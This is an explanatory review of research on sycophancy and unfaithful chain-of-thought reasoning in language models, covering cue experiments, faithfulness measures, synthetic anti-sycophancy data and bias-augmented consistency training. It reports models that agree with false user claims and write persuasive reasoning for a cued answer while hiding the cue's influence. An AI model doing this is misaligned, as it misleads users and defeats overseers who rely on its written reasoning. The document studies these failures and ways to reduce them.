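# Training language models to resist biased and sycophantic chain-of-thought reasoning

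## How a cue in the prompt bends a model's written reasoning

Large language models tend to answer hard questions better when they first write out their reasoning step by step. Researchers call this text the chain of thought. It also lets a person check the steps for mistakes, which is hard to do with a bare answer. This check is useful only if the steps show what led to the answer, and often they do not. A remark from the user such as "I think it's B" may be no evidence that B is right, yet it can push the model towards B, and the chain of thought then argues for B without mentioning the remark. A *cue* is a feature of the prompt that pushes the model towards an answer without being evidence for it. *Biased reasoning* is a chain of thought that argues for the cue's answer without saying that the cue mattered. When the cue is the user's opinion, the behaviour is a form of *sycophancy*, which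 means agreeing with or deferring to the user at the expense of accuracy.

The effect is easiest to see when the same model answers the same question with and without a cue. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees et al., 2024) gives an example in which GPT-3.5, an OpenAI chat model, was asked how oil spills affect the nutrients available to plants. On the *clean prompt*, which contained only the question, the model reasoned that a spill usually reduces nutrients, and picked option A. On the *cued prompt*, which added a nudge towards B, it reasoned that oil can break down and leave plants with more nutrients on balance, and picked B. Neither argument is absurd, and someone who saw only the second could not tell from the text that the nudge had influenced it.

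Sometimes the written reasoning supports the biased answer poorly. On a property law question, GPT-3.5 correctly chose C when the prompt contained no cue. When the user began by remarking that in their experience option A usually holds, the model listed six facts of the case and chose A without discussing the law. Another question was about what bereaved people report as most helpful, and the model first answered correctly that others should stay in close contact. When the user doubted this and asked whether it was sure, GPT-3.5 switched to the option of staying away and claimed that surveys had consistently shown this to be among the most helpful things, the reverse of what the surveys in the question had found.

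### The experiment of 2023

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) planted cues in multiple-choice questions for GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude 1.0. One cue was to order the options in the worked examples so that the right answer always fell on the same letter. Another was a suggestion from the user that a particular option could be correct. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the review *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks and that the models' explanations never mentioned the reordering. The models instead gave detailed arguments for whichever wrong answer the cue favoured.

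The 36% figure is a worst case from models that their makers have long since replaced. Cues can also lose their effect on newer models. When Chua and colleagues tried the pattern in which the answer is always the same letter on a mid-2023 release of GPT-3.5, it no longer swayed the model enough to be worth studying, though the user's suggestion still did. A result about one cue and one model may not hold for the next model.

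The finding that models rarely mention the cue's influence did hold up. Chua and colleagues tested nine kinds of cue and read by hand 1,040 answers that followed the cue, from GPT-3.5 and versions of it they had trained further. For seven of the nine kinds, no chain of thought mentioned the cue's influence. When the cue was the user's suggestion, GPT-3.5 mentioned its influence in 4% of 84 cases.

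They also rated the coherence of the biased reasoning. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions from many academic subjects, 27.2% of the GPT-3.5 answers they reviewed reached the cue's answer by a coherent argument, and another 24.1% did so with an obvious flaw, such as a last line that contradicted the steps. One coherent answer argued that a falling stock of capital goods would strengthen economic growth by suggesting that firms were switching to newer and more efficient technology. Readers who can't check the subject can still notice a contradiction, but a smooth argument gives them no sign of an error, and human raters who find it convincing may reward the model for it.

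### Verbalization and faithfulness

*Verbalization* means stating in the chain of thought that a cue influenced the answer. It is fairly easy to test, since a person or another model can read the text and look for the statement. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the chain of thought reflects what determined the answer. It is much harder to test, because nobody can directly observe what determined the answer, and researchers have defined faithfulness in different ways.

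Chua and colleagues define faithfulness by prediction. An explanation is faithful if a person who has read it can correctly anticipate what the model will do on related inputs. The oil-spill reasoning fails this test, since a reader of the clean version would expect the model to keep saying that spills reduce nutrients. Barez and colleagues define faithfulness by cause and set four conditions. Each step has to matter, so that replacing it with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion has to depend on the written steps and not on something unstated. The explanation has to include every important cause of the answer. The reasoning should also be sound, though they apply this condition more loosely, because a model can reason badly and report its bad reasoning accurately. Suppose the prompt for a triangle problem contains the false line that 5, 12 and 13 add up to 32. A model that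 works through Pythagoras correctly and then answers 32 without mentioning that line has given steps that did not produce its answer.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain of thought can be accurate in what it includes even if it omits the cue, because it compresses a computation that runs along many paths at once and will always leave things out. They sampled 128 answers per cued question from three small models and estimated the chance that at least one of sixteen answers swayed by the cue would mention it. When the cue was a Stanford professor's opinion, the chance was close to 0.9 for Google's Gemma-3-4B but below 0.5 for two of Meta's Llama models. More sampling hardly raised the chance when the cue was in metadata tags or a pattern of black squares.

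Their other experiment swaps the reasoning between prompts. Write p(prompt, reasoning) for the probability that the model gives the cue's answer after that prompt and that reasoning. Then:

- direct effect = p(cued prompt, clean reasoning) − p(clean prompt, clean reasoning)
- indirect effect = p(clean prompt, cued reasoning) − p(clean prompt, clean reasoning)

The indirect effect measures the influence of the written reasoning alone, because the prompt paired with it contains no cue. For the professor's opinion, this effect differed reliably from zero in all three small models on every dataset, even where the reasoning never mentioned the professor. The reasoning therefore contributed to the answer and did not merely justify a decision already made. This seems a fair correction to loose talk of unfaithfulness. However, reasoning that passes on a cue's influence without naming the cue is a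 problem for anyone trying to check an answer. Barez and colleagues concede that tests of verbalization can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable amount of it is still dangerous.

### Newer models

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought is not enough to explain a model's answer unless a further test supports it, though it is still useful for monitoring. They think the field has been careless about this, because 217 of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought built a method or a safety argument on the assumption that the text reflects the model's real computation. Their main figures on how often models mention a cue come from Chen and colleagues (2025), who found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged a planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

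Both of those models date from early 2025, and later measurements look better, at least on the surface. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested twelve open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of cue. Among the 10,276 answers that switched to the cue's option, the chain of thought acknowledged the cue in 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate was lowest for social cues, at 53.9% for a professor's opinion and 35.5% for the claim that the model itself had chosen the option in an earlier conversation.

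These rates depend heavily on the judging method. The figures above come from a single judge model, which found that models acknowledged the professor's opinion 53.9% of the time. A pipeline that searched for keywords first and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models put that rate at 97.3%. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, while Chen and colleagues measured 39%. He suspects the gap comes from his blunter cues, a possible update to the model and a looser standard of acknowledgment. The ranking of models is probably more informative than any single percentage. By a rough keyword count, the reasoning text mentioned the cue about 87.5% of the time and the final answer only 28.6%, so a user who never opens the reasoning would usually not see the cue mentioned.

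Less is certain about the strongest commercial models, because outsiders mostly cannot see their raw reasoning. A LessWrong post, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, ran cue tests on recent models including Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and notes that these models, like the GPT and Gemini ones, expose only a summary of their reasoning. Anthropic writes that Opus 4.8's reasoning is a good reflection of what the model goes on to do. That is the developer's own assessment, and it concerns whether the reasoning predicts later actions, not whether it names what caused an answer.

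### Measuring the pull of a cue

A model that pays no attention to cues will still land on the cue's wrong answer now and then, because it makes mistakes. Any measure of the cue's pull has to take those accidents out. The *biased reasoning rate* (BRR) of Chua and colleagues does this by subtraction:

BRR = (share of cued prompts on which the model gives the cue's wrong answer) − (share of clean prompts on which it gives that same wrong answer)

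When the user suggested a wrong answer, GPT-3.5 gave that answer on 35.5% of the test questions. Without the suggestion, it gave the same answer 12.5% of the time. The biased reasoning rate (BRR) is the difference, 23 percentage points. Over 600 questions, this comes to 213 wrong answers that match the suggestion, 75 of which the model would have given anyway.

The 12.5% is about what we would expect if GPT-3.5 spread its wrong answers evenly. It got 61.7% of the clean questions right, which leaves 38.3% to divide among three wrong options, or nearly 13% each. With the same even spread, a weaker model that got only 40% right would choose each wrong option 20% of the time, so without the subtraction it would look more swayed than GPT-3.5 even if cues had no effect on it. The subtraction also keeps a training method from getting credit for resisting cues when it has only made the model more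 accurate.

The BRR is based on models' answers, not their reasoning, so it measures biased reasoning only if models don't mention the cue. This is why the hand count of 1,040 answers matters. If a model began to write openly that it was following the user's guess, its BRR would not change. The cue in these tests also always points to a wrong answer, so a model that treated every suggestion as false would never pick the suggested option. It would score −12.5, which looks better than the score of an unbiased model.

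### Tools for changing a model and looking inside it

*Supervised fine-tuning* continues a model's training on a chosen set of prompts, each paired with a target response. It adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each token (a word or piece of a word) of the target response more probable. To train a model to resist cues, the obvious approach is to pair a prompt that contains a cue with a response that the cue did not influence.

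Preference training uses comparisons between responses. In *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common version, each prompt comes with two responses, one of which a person or a model has marked as better. Training raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, and uses a frozen copy of the original model to limit how far the trained model drifts from it. If the people marking the responses prefer agreement, the model learns to agree, which is one source of sycophancy. *Reinforcement learning* uses no target text. The model writes its own responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring responses more frequent. The model can reach a high score by any route, so if the reward depends only on the final letter, a right answer with bad reasoning gets full marks.

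Other methods work on a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Most language models are stacks of layers. For every token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer reads the list and adds to it. These running totals are called the *residual stream*. Researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with many dimensions, look for a direction in that space associated with some behaviour, and then shift the activations along it.

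A *linear probe* is a simple way to look for such a direction. It is a small classifier that predicts a label, such as whether the text contains a certain kind of step, from a weighted sum of the activations. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained probes on a DeepSeek model's activations while it reread its own analyses of possible security flaws in code. The probes detected steps such as tracing the data flow with a score (AUC) between 0.84 and 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but classifiers that saw only the words did about as well. So the probes showed that the activations contained this information, which could have come from simply reading the text, but not that the model used it to decide. To test whether the model used it, the researchers flattened the activations along the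 probe's direction. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, against 5 to 11 for random directions, which is evidence of influence, though not overwhelming.

Probes may detect a cue's influence even when the written reasoning doesn't mention it. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that probes applied before the first word of reasoning predicted the use of a planted cue as well as a model that read the whole chain of thought did.

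### Ignoring, admitting and weighing

An intervention against biased reasoning could change a model's behavior in one of three ways. The model could ignore the cue and answer as it would without it. It could keep following the cue but say so in its chain of thought. Or it could give the user's opinion the weight it deserves as evidence.

Ignoring cues and admitting their influence do not always go together in ordinary models, which have not been trained for either. The table shows five of the twelve models that Young tested.

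| Model | Cued answers that switched to the cue's option | Switched answers whose reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% |

MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged cues about equally often, but DeepSeek-R1 followed them twice as much. Seed-1.6-Flash was among the hardest to sway and the least likely of all twelve to mention the cue when it was swayed. (The switching rates have no baseline subtracted, so some of the switches may be accidents.)

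Training a model to ignore cues gives it no practice in reporting them, so it may or may not mention the ones that still influence it. After Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 to resist the user's suggestions, they read 42 answers that had followed one anyway, and none mentioned it. The original model mentioned the suggestion in 4% of cases, so the samples are too small to show a decline, but there is no sign of improvement. The trained model is more faithful by the predictive definition, because its reasoning on the prompt without the cue is again a good guide to what it does on the prompt with it. By the causal conditions of Barez and colleagues, however, an answer that follows the suggestion without mentioning it is still just as incomplete.

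Weighing a user's opinion is different, because the opinion is sometimes evidence. Suppose a question has two options, and a model on its own gives A a 60% chance and B 40%, but the user says B. If users are right half the time on such questions, the remark carries no information and the model should stay with A. If they are right 80% of the time, the chance of B becomes 0.4 × 0.8 / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), about 73%, and the model should switch. A model that had learned to ignore users would wrongly stay with A, and a test in which the user is always mistaken would not reveal the error. Chua and colleagues addressed part of this problem by pointing the cue at a random option in their training data, so that it was sometimes right and the model could not learn simply to do the opposite. This teaches a model that suggestions are uninformative, but not how to recognize when they are informative.

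A model can admit that it followed a cue and still give the cue too much weight. If it writes "the professor says B, so I will go with B", it is open about its reason but may be giving the professor far too much credit. Models also sometimes follow a good suggestion for good reasons without mentioning it. The *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* post found that models were more faithful about wrong cues than about right ones. Part of that gap may come from the judging, which required the response both to mention the cue and to use it. Use is hard to establish when the model could have reached the right answer by itself.

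## Synthetic data that separates the truth from the user's opinion

One of the first training methods for reducing sycophancy was to give a model thousands of questions on which the user's opinion had nothing to do with the right answer. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, generated such questions automatically from public datasets. They worked at Google DeepMind on PaLM, a family of models that Google has since replaced, so their numbers are dated. Researchers still use the method as a baseline, however, and its gaps help explain what later methods had to add.

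### Agreement in the PaLM models

The researchers first measured how much the models agreed with users on questions that have no correct answer. They used three existing sets: survey questions for researchers in natural language processing, survey questions on philosophy, and a quiz on political views. In each prompt, a user gives a short biography that reveals their view, and the model picks an option. The score is the share of answers that match the user's view. Without the biography, the models had no strong preference for those answers, so a high score comes from the biography.

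PaLM's agreement with the user rose with model size, by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion. Wei and colleagues saw no clear reason for this, but suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option the user would favour. If so, the small models agreed less only because they were worse at identifying that option.

Instruction tuning, which is further training on many tasks phrased as instructions, also increased agreement with the user. After it, the 8-billion-parameter model repeated the user's view 26.0% more often. The researchers suspect that the tuning data has no examples that distinguish an instruction from an opinion, so the model learns to follow both. In preliminary tests they found little of this behaviour in ChatGPT and Bard, the commercial chatbots of the time. Other cues may still sway those models, since GPT-3.5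 followed a suggested answer in the experiments of Chua and colleagues.

On an opinion question, a model that agrees with the user isn't wrong. Wei and colleagues therefore wrote 2,500 false addition statements, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. To get each false answer, they multiplied the true sum of two numbers between 1 and 50 by a random factor of at least 100,000. When the prompt contained no opinion, every instruction-tuned model except the smallest disagreed with the statements nearly 100% of the time. When the researchers added to the prompt that John Doe, a professor of mathematics, agreed with the statement, the models tended to switch to agreeing. Ignorance can't explain the switch, because the same models had rejected the same sums when the prompt contained no opinion.

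### Building one training example

The recipe turns a labelled text into a question with a known answer and attaches an irrelevant opinion to it. One example from the paper goes like this:

1. Take a text and its label from a public dataset. Here the text is "this movie is great" and the label is positive sentiment.
2. Make a claim from the pair. The program chooses at random between a true claim (the text is positive sentiment) and a false one (it is not). Here it chooses the true claim.
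3. Invent a user. The program draws a name from a list of 10,000, an age between 30 and 90, and two universities from a list of ten. This gives Daniel Acevedo, a 69-year-old professor at Stanford with a linguistics doctorate from MIT.
4. Choose at random whether the user agrees with the claim. Professor Acevedo disagrees.
5. Put the options "Agree" and "Disagree" in random order and write the target response, which follows the truth of the claim. Here it is one sentence choosing option A, "Agree".

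Steps 2 and 4 are independent, so the user is right half the time. A model that always agreed or always disagreed with the user would get half the training questions wrong. To do better, a model has to judge the claim.

The claims came from 17 datasets covering tasks such as spotting irony, detecting paraphrases and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. These datasets provide about 1.7 million text–label pairs, from which the researchers sampled 100,000. They mixed the new data with ordinary instruction-tuning data in a five-to-one ratio and trained for 1,000 steps. Training took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and six hours on 512 chips for the largest.

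Training past 1,000 steps did not help, and the models slowly began to agree with users more again on the opinion questions. The models also needed at least a small amount of ordinary data to do well on the false sums.

### The filter

Before training, Wei and colleagues asked each model to judge every claim without the user's introduction, and discarded the examples that model got wrong. Each model therefore trained on its own subset of the 100,000 examples.

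When the model cannot judge a claim at all, the best it can do is give each answer a 50% chance, because the user's opinion is random and doesn't predict the target. If the data contains many such examples, the model may learn to guess whenever a user states an opinion, rather than to set the opinion aside as intended.

The researchers tested this by training models with and without the filter, then running the false-addition test with the professor's endorsement. The 62-billion-parameter model was close to perfect when every wrongly judged claim was removed, but erratic with no filtering. A second 62-billion-parameter model, initially trained for longer, also did best with the filter. The researchers left the 540-billion-parameter model out of the comparison to save computing.

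The filter keeps only examples where the model answered the bare claim correctly, so the training target is always the answer the model already gave when no user opinion was present. Fine-tuning therefore in effect teaches the model to answer as it would without the user's opinion, a side effect that the paper doesn't discuss at length. This is close to consistency training, except that only the final letter has to match and the labels determine which questions are used.

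### Results by model size and test

On the opinion questions, all four models matched the user's view less often after training on the synthetic data. The drop was 8.8% for the 8-billion-parameter model, 4.7% for the standard 62-billion model, 10.0% for the 62-billion model with longer initial training, and between 4.7% and 8.8% for the 540-billion model. Instruction tuning alone had increased the rate by 26.0% in the smallest model, so the synthetic data reversed only part of that increase. But the synthetic data contained only claims with a correct answer, so even a modest effect on questions of pure opinion is some evidence that the training generalized.

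Training changed the false-addition results more. The three larger models became nearly perfect at rejecting the false sums, whether or not the professor endorsed them, even though the training data contained no mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model instead began to agree with the false statements every time. Wei and colleagues think it was too small to judge the training claims. It did little better than chance on them, and since about half of all guesses between two options are right, the filter would have kept many claims the model didn't understand.

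There are two reasons to be careful with the near-perfect scores. Every sum in the test was false, so a model that had only learned to disagree with arithmetic claims would also have scored 100%. The researchers considered adding true sums but decided against it because the models, especially the small ones, could not reliably recognize a correct sum even without a user's opinion. The test prompt also closely resembles the training prompt, since in both a professor introduces himself, states a view on a claim and asks whether the model agrees. Agreement with the user fell most on the sums and the NLP survey questions, which have a similar format, and less on the philosophy and politics questions, which are worded differently.

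All of these tests used the same kind of cue as the training data, a user's stated or implied opinion. Wei and colleagues did not test a held-out cue, such as a pattern in the order of the options.

### What the data does not train

The recipe needs a correct label for every claim. Public datasets supply hundreds of thousands of labels for sentiment and paraphrase, but labels are scarce for contested medical questions and long legal arguments, where a user's mistaken opinion could do more harm. The filter adds to this problem by discarding the questions on which the model is most likely to need the user's help.

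The target is a single short sentence that names an option. None of the generated examples contains a chain of thought, so the training never shows a model how to reason through a question while a user is pressing for the wrong answer. Wei and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning on two general benchmarks and found that scores changed by between −1.5% and +3.1%, which is within the range that extra instruction tuning alone produced. This shows that the training did not damage reasoning, but the benchmark questions contained no user opinions, so it remains unclear whether a cue still biases the reasoning. Longer written targets would not settle this either, since a model can learn from them to sound independent and still follow the cue.

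How much this gap matters probably depends on whether the cue affects the model's reasoning or only its final answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) report in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* that the small models they studied often reasoned to one conclusion and then gave the opposite as their final answer. In that case, correcting the final answer might be enough. In the GPT-3.5 examples about oil spills and property law, the bias had shaped the argument, and a one-letter training target gives the model no example of a better argument.

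This data teaches a model that a user's opinion carries no information, as do the random suggestions in the training data of Chua and colleagues. A model that applies this too broadly might ignore users who know better or stop accepting good corrections.

### The recipe as a baseline

Later researchers have compared their own methods with versions of this training, which gives a rough idea of how well it works in other settings.

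This method worked best where training and testing were most alike. Mytsyk and colleagues used it to train SmolLM3-3B, a small open model from Hugging Face, on 800 true/false questions. They then tested the model on 100 other questions, each asked with and without a misleading remark from the user. The remark changed the model's answer on 24% of questions before training and 1% afterwards. Accuracy with the remark rose by 22 percentage points. After training with the researchers' own method, which uses reinforcement learning and needs no labels, the model changed its answer on 4% of questions. That method took about 80 times as much computing. The synthetic data result comes from one training run and a small test set drawn from the same collection as the training questions, so it is weak evidence of how the method handles other kinds of pressure.

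In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) compared the recipe with their own method, which retrains only a small share of a model's neurons. They followed Wei's code on two sizes of Gemma 2, an open model family from Google, and ran the same three opinion tests. The table gives the share of answers that sided with the user, where 50% is chance.

| Test | Gemma-2-2B before | Gemma-2-2B after | Gemma-2-9B before | Gemma-2-9B after |
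|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLP survey | 91.3% | 49.3% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Philosophy survey | 90.4% | 79.7% | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Political quiz | 50.2% | 49.1% | 74.2% | 74.6% |

The smaller Gemma model stopped favouring the user on the NLP survey, the test most like the training prompts, and improved only a little on philosophy. The larger model did not improve on any of the three tests. This reverses the PaLM pattern, in which only the smallest model failed on the false sums, so model size does not predict whether the recipe will work. The training did make the larger Gemma less inclined to side with the user in a dispute with a friend, which was measured on a separate test.

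Some results got worse. Both Gemma models became more accepting of users' delusional statements. They also chose the sycophantic response more often on a set of 53 open-ended questions, but the differences amount to three answers out of 27 for the smaller model and two for the larger.

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023), in *Are You Sure?*, studied a different cue, pressure after an answer. They let ten models answer a question and then challenged them with remarks such as "Are you sure?". The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and their accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average. Fine-tuning Mistral-7B, an open model, on synthetic conversations like these reduced its accuracy loss under challenge from 9.5 to 3.8 points. Filtering the data as Wei did brought no significant gain. Filtering may matter mainly when the training set contains many claims the model can't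 judge, as it probably did for PaLM. Mytsyk and colleagues got their strong result without filtering, but their model already answered nearly all the questions correctly when it wasn't under pressure.

The hardest test so far is *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025), which altered 504 competition mathematics problems so that each asked for a proof of something false, and counted how often a model gave a "proof" anyway. Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba, did so in 55.6% of cases. Supervised fine-tuning on false theorems lowered the rate only to 51.0%, although the model also solved somewhat more of the original problems. The task requires a long argument, and the false claim is part of the request itself, so there is no stated opinion to disregard. Many of the problems were also too hard for the models tested. On the proof problems, even GPT-5, the best of these models, gave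 a false proof in 47.7% of cases where it could not solve the original problem, against 21.5% where it could. Wei's filter would have removed such problems from the training data, since it keeps only the claims a model can already judge.

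## Training for the same reasoning with and without the cue

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues first posted in 2024, takes the reasoning a model wrote without a cue in the prompt and trains the model to write the same reasoning when the cue is there. This relies on the model often reasoning sensibly about a question until a cue is added. The synthetic data of Wei and colleagues requires a correct label for every claim and has no reasoning in its targets, whereas BCT needs no labels and can train on whole chains of thought.

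### How BCT works

Making and using one training pair takes three steps:

1. Put a multiple-choice question to the model without any cue and ask it to reason step by step. Keep the response, whether or not the answer is right.
2. Choose one of the options at random and add a cue that favours it, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B.
3. Fine-tune the model on the cued prompt, with the response from step 1 as the target.

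In the oil-spill example, BCT would leave the nudge towards B in the prompt and train the model to write the argument for A that it gave without the nudge.

For each pair, training lowers the quantity

loss = −log p(clean response | cued prompt)

where p is the probability that the current model gives to the whole text of the clean response. The original model wrote that text without seeing the cue. Averaged over many samples, the loss is therefore lowest when the trained model responds to the cued prompt exactly as the original model responded to the clean one. Suppose the original model picks A on 70% of attempts at some question and B, C and D on 10% each. A perfectly trained model would pick B on 10% of attempts whether the user suggested B, suggested C or said nothing.

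BCT doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If the model gets the clean question wrong, BCT trains it to get the cued question wrong in the same way. GPT-3.5 answered 91% of the questions correctly in the easiest training set and 59% in the hardest, so a fair number of the targets contained reasoning for a wrong option. Those targets would be harmful in a method meant to raise accuracy, but they still show the model reasoning as if the cue were absent. The method should therefore also work on questions whose answers nobody can check.

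The cue points to a random option. With four options, the suggestion is right about a quarter of the time, so the model cannot learn simply to reject whatever the user suggests. Picking only wrong options would also require labels for the correct answers.

### The experiment on GPT-3.5

Chua and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the June 2023 release of GPT-3.5 Turbo. That model is long obsolete and the numbers below are only of historical interest, but later researchers have reused the design and the test suite.

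The training set contained 10,000 cued prompts with clean responses. Half of the responses included reasoning and half gave only an answer, so that the model could still respond either way. The researchers added another 10,000 examples of ordinary instruction following, with responses that GPT-3.5 itself wrote, to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions.

The only cue in training was the user's suggestion of an answer. To vary it, the researchers had GPT-4 write 64 paraphrases, placed the suggestion at different points in the prompt, and added a version in which the user doubts an option. (As the paper describes that last version, the user doubts the correct option, which would take a label. The other versions need none.)

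Further training on a model's own text may change its behaviour even without a cue. The researchers therefore trained a control model on the same amount of text, with clean prompts in place of the cued ones, which they call self-training. They ran each kind of training eight times and averaged the results.

For most cues, the test used 600 questions, 150 from each of four collections not used in training. The collections cover academic exams, logic, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Eight of the nine cues were also absent from training.

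### Results on nine cues

The table gives the biased reasoning rate (BRR) in percentage points for the original model, the control and the BCT model. The last column is the BCT model's rate divided by the original model's, so 1 means no change and 0 means the cue no longer has any effect.

| Cue | What the prompt contains | GPT-3.5 | Control | BCT | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | The user thinks a certain option is right | 23 | 16 | 3 | .14 |
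| "Are you sure?" | The user questions a correct first answer | 50 | 39 | 17 | .34 |
| Planted answer | A wrong answer that looks like the model's own earlier reply | 33 | 32 | 25 | .74 |
| Wrong example | The same question, already answered wrongly, among the worked examples | 36 | 28 | 10 | .29 |
| Argument | Someone's reasoning for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | .89 |
| Black squares | A square beside the right answers in the examples and beside a wrong one in the question | 52 | 34 | 21 | .41 |
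| Hindsight | Examples of bets where good decisions always turn out well, then one where they do not match | 34 | 33 | 25 | .73 |
| Fun fact | A trivial remark about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 | .42 |
| Answer order | Two texts to compare, in either order | 51 | 48 | 49 | .95 |
| Average of the eight held-out cues | | 43 | 38 | 27 | .63 |

"Are you sure?" and answer order do not favour a fixed option, so for these the figure is simply how often the model changed its answer. (One appendix table in the paper has the argument and fun-fact rows the wrong way round. The accuracy figures support the version given here.)

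The effect of the trained cue almost disappeared after BCT. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the original model got 48.0% of the questions right and the BCT model got 59.0%, about the same as the BCT model's 59.4% with no suggestion.

The average for the held-out cues fell by 16 points, or 37%, the figure Chua and colleagues emphasize. The control's average fell by 5 points without any cues in training, so the cued prompts account for about 11 points of the drop. Measured against the control, the reduction is 29%. The BCT model did better than the control on every held-out cue except answer order, and the researchers report that these differences were far too large to be due to chance.

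### Where the training carried over and where it did not

The ratios for the held-out cues run from .29 to .95, and Chua and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in them. A cue's similarity to the training cue predicts its ratio poorly. A planted answer resembles a user's suggestion in putting forward a particular option, but its ratio was .74, higher than the .41 for the black squares, which contain no statement at all.

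The researchers offer an explanation for each of the two weakest cases. Most of the cues probably work by drawing the model's attention to an option. The argument cue also supplies finished reasoning that the model can copy, and the training prompts contained no such reasoning. The researchers also found that GPT-3.5 changed its answer far less often when it had written out its reasoning before the user asked "Are you sure?", apparently because it copied its earlier argument, which fits this explanation.

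For answer order, the prompt contains no biasing text that the model could learn to disregard. BCT is also limited here because it needs a version of the prompt without the cue, and every list of options has an order.

Varying the wording of the training cue mattered much more than the amount of cued data. When the researchers trained on a single phrasing of the user's suggestion, the held-out ratio rose from .63 to .80, not far from the control's .88. With 2,000 cued prompts in a set of 100,000 examples, the ratio was .66. Anyone repeating the training would probably gain more from varied cues than from a larger number of them.

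I would not rely on the held-out average to predict results for cues that nobody has thought of. It covers eight cues, nearly all in multiple-choice questions, and the result for any one of them could have been anything from a large drop to none.

### Coherent biased reasoning

Biased reasoning is hardest to catch when it is *coherent*, with steps that agree with each other and support the cue's answer. On a question about how Bentham related morality to theology, the model used his utilitarianism to argue for a wrong option, and the reviewer gave the argument full marks for coherence.

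To see whether BCT reduces this kind of reasoning, Chua and colleagues reviewed 971 responses to academic exam questions from the three models. They rated the coherence of the 439 that followed the cue on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one, and counted a 4 or 5 as coherent.

| Model | Coherent biased reasoning | Incoherent biased reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 27.2% | 24.1% |
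| Control | 21.9% | 24.7% |
| BCT | 15.1% | 20.8% |

The coherent share fell by almost half and the incoherent share by about a seventh. That is encouraging, because a method that relies on people to mark bad steps would tend to remove the clumsy arguments and leave the persuasive ones. The researchers could not judge the correct answers to many of these questions, and BCT did not require them to. The figures are rough, though, with a margin of error of four or five points each, and the control accounts for 5 of the 12 points by which the coherent share fell.

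### Training on answers alone

Chua and colleagues tested whether training on answers alone also changes a model's reasoning. They ran BCT with bare answers as the targets, added a few clean examples with reasoning so that the model would not lose the ability to reason step by step, and then tested it with step-by-step prompts. The held-out ratio was .70, against .62 in the matching comparison for BCT with reasoning. Most of the benefit therefore carried over to step-by-step reasoning, even though the cued training examples contained no reasoning.

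The gap varied across cues. The model trained on bare answers followed the hindsight cue more often than the original model did (51.5% against 47.6%), while the model trained with reasoning followed it less often (38.2%). A model may need training on good reasoning to resist spurious patterns in worked examples, though one cue is weak evidence for that.

Other evidence supports training the reasoning. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of reasoning models that take images as well as text, replaced the reasoning a model had written under pressure with the reasoning it had written without pressure. On a reasoning-heavy task, this reversed most of the sycophantic answers.

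### What the training cost

The BCT model and the control both lost about two points of accuracy on clean prompts (61.7% to 59.4% for the BCT model), so the loss seems to come from self-training in general. On MT-Bench, which grades responses to open-ended requests out of ten, the BCT model scored 8.41 and the original model 8.35. Training without the instruction data gave a slightly lower score.

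The training did clearer harm on tasks that ask the model to go along with a user's mistake, such as copying out a passage exactly, errors included. Accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%, while the control reached 49.5%. Chua and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to ignore misleading remarks from users and extended this to instructions that merely look misleading. The drop matters in practice because editors and software testers often need a faulty text left as it is.

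Later work found larger losses in ability in some settings. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on fixed consistency targets, as in BCT, lowered scores on a set of 500 mathematics problems by as much as 28 points. In the paper's alternative, the model writes its own response to the cued prompt, and training corrects that response using what the same model would say given the clean prompt. Sycophancy was 15.4% at baseline, 11.2% with fixed targets and 8.1% with the alternative, which largely avoided the losses in ability. One plausible reason is that the alternative trains on text the model would currently write, whereas fixed targets may become less like the model's own writing as training goes on.

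### Is the reasoning more faithful?

Chua and colleagues judge faithfulness by whether the reasoning lets a reader predict what the model will do on related inputs. BCT helps by this standard because the model learns to reason the same way with and without the cue. They add that consistency is often easier to check than correctness, so the approach could work on questions too hard for people to grade.

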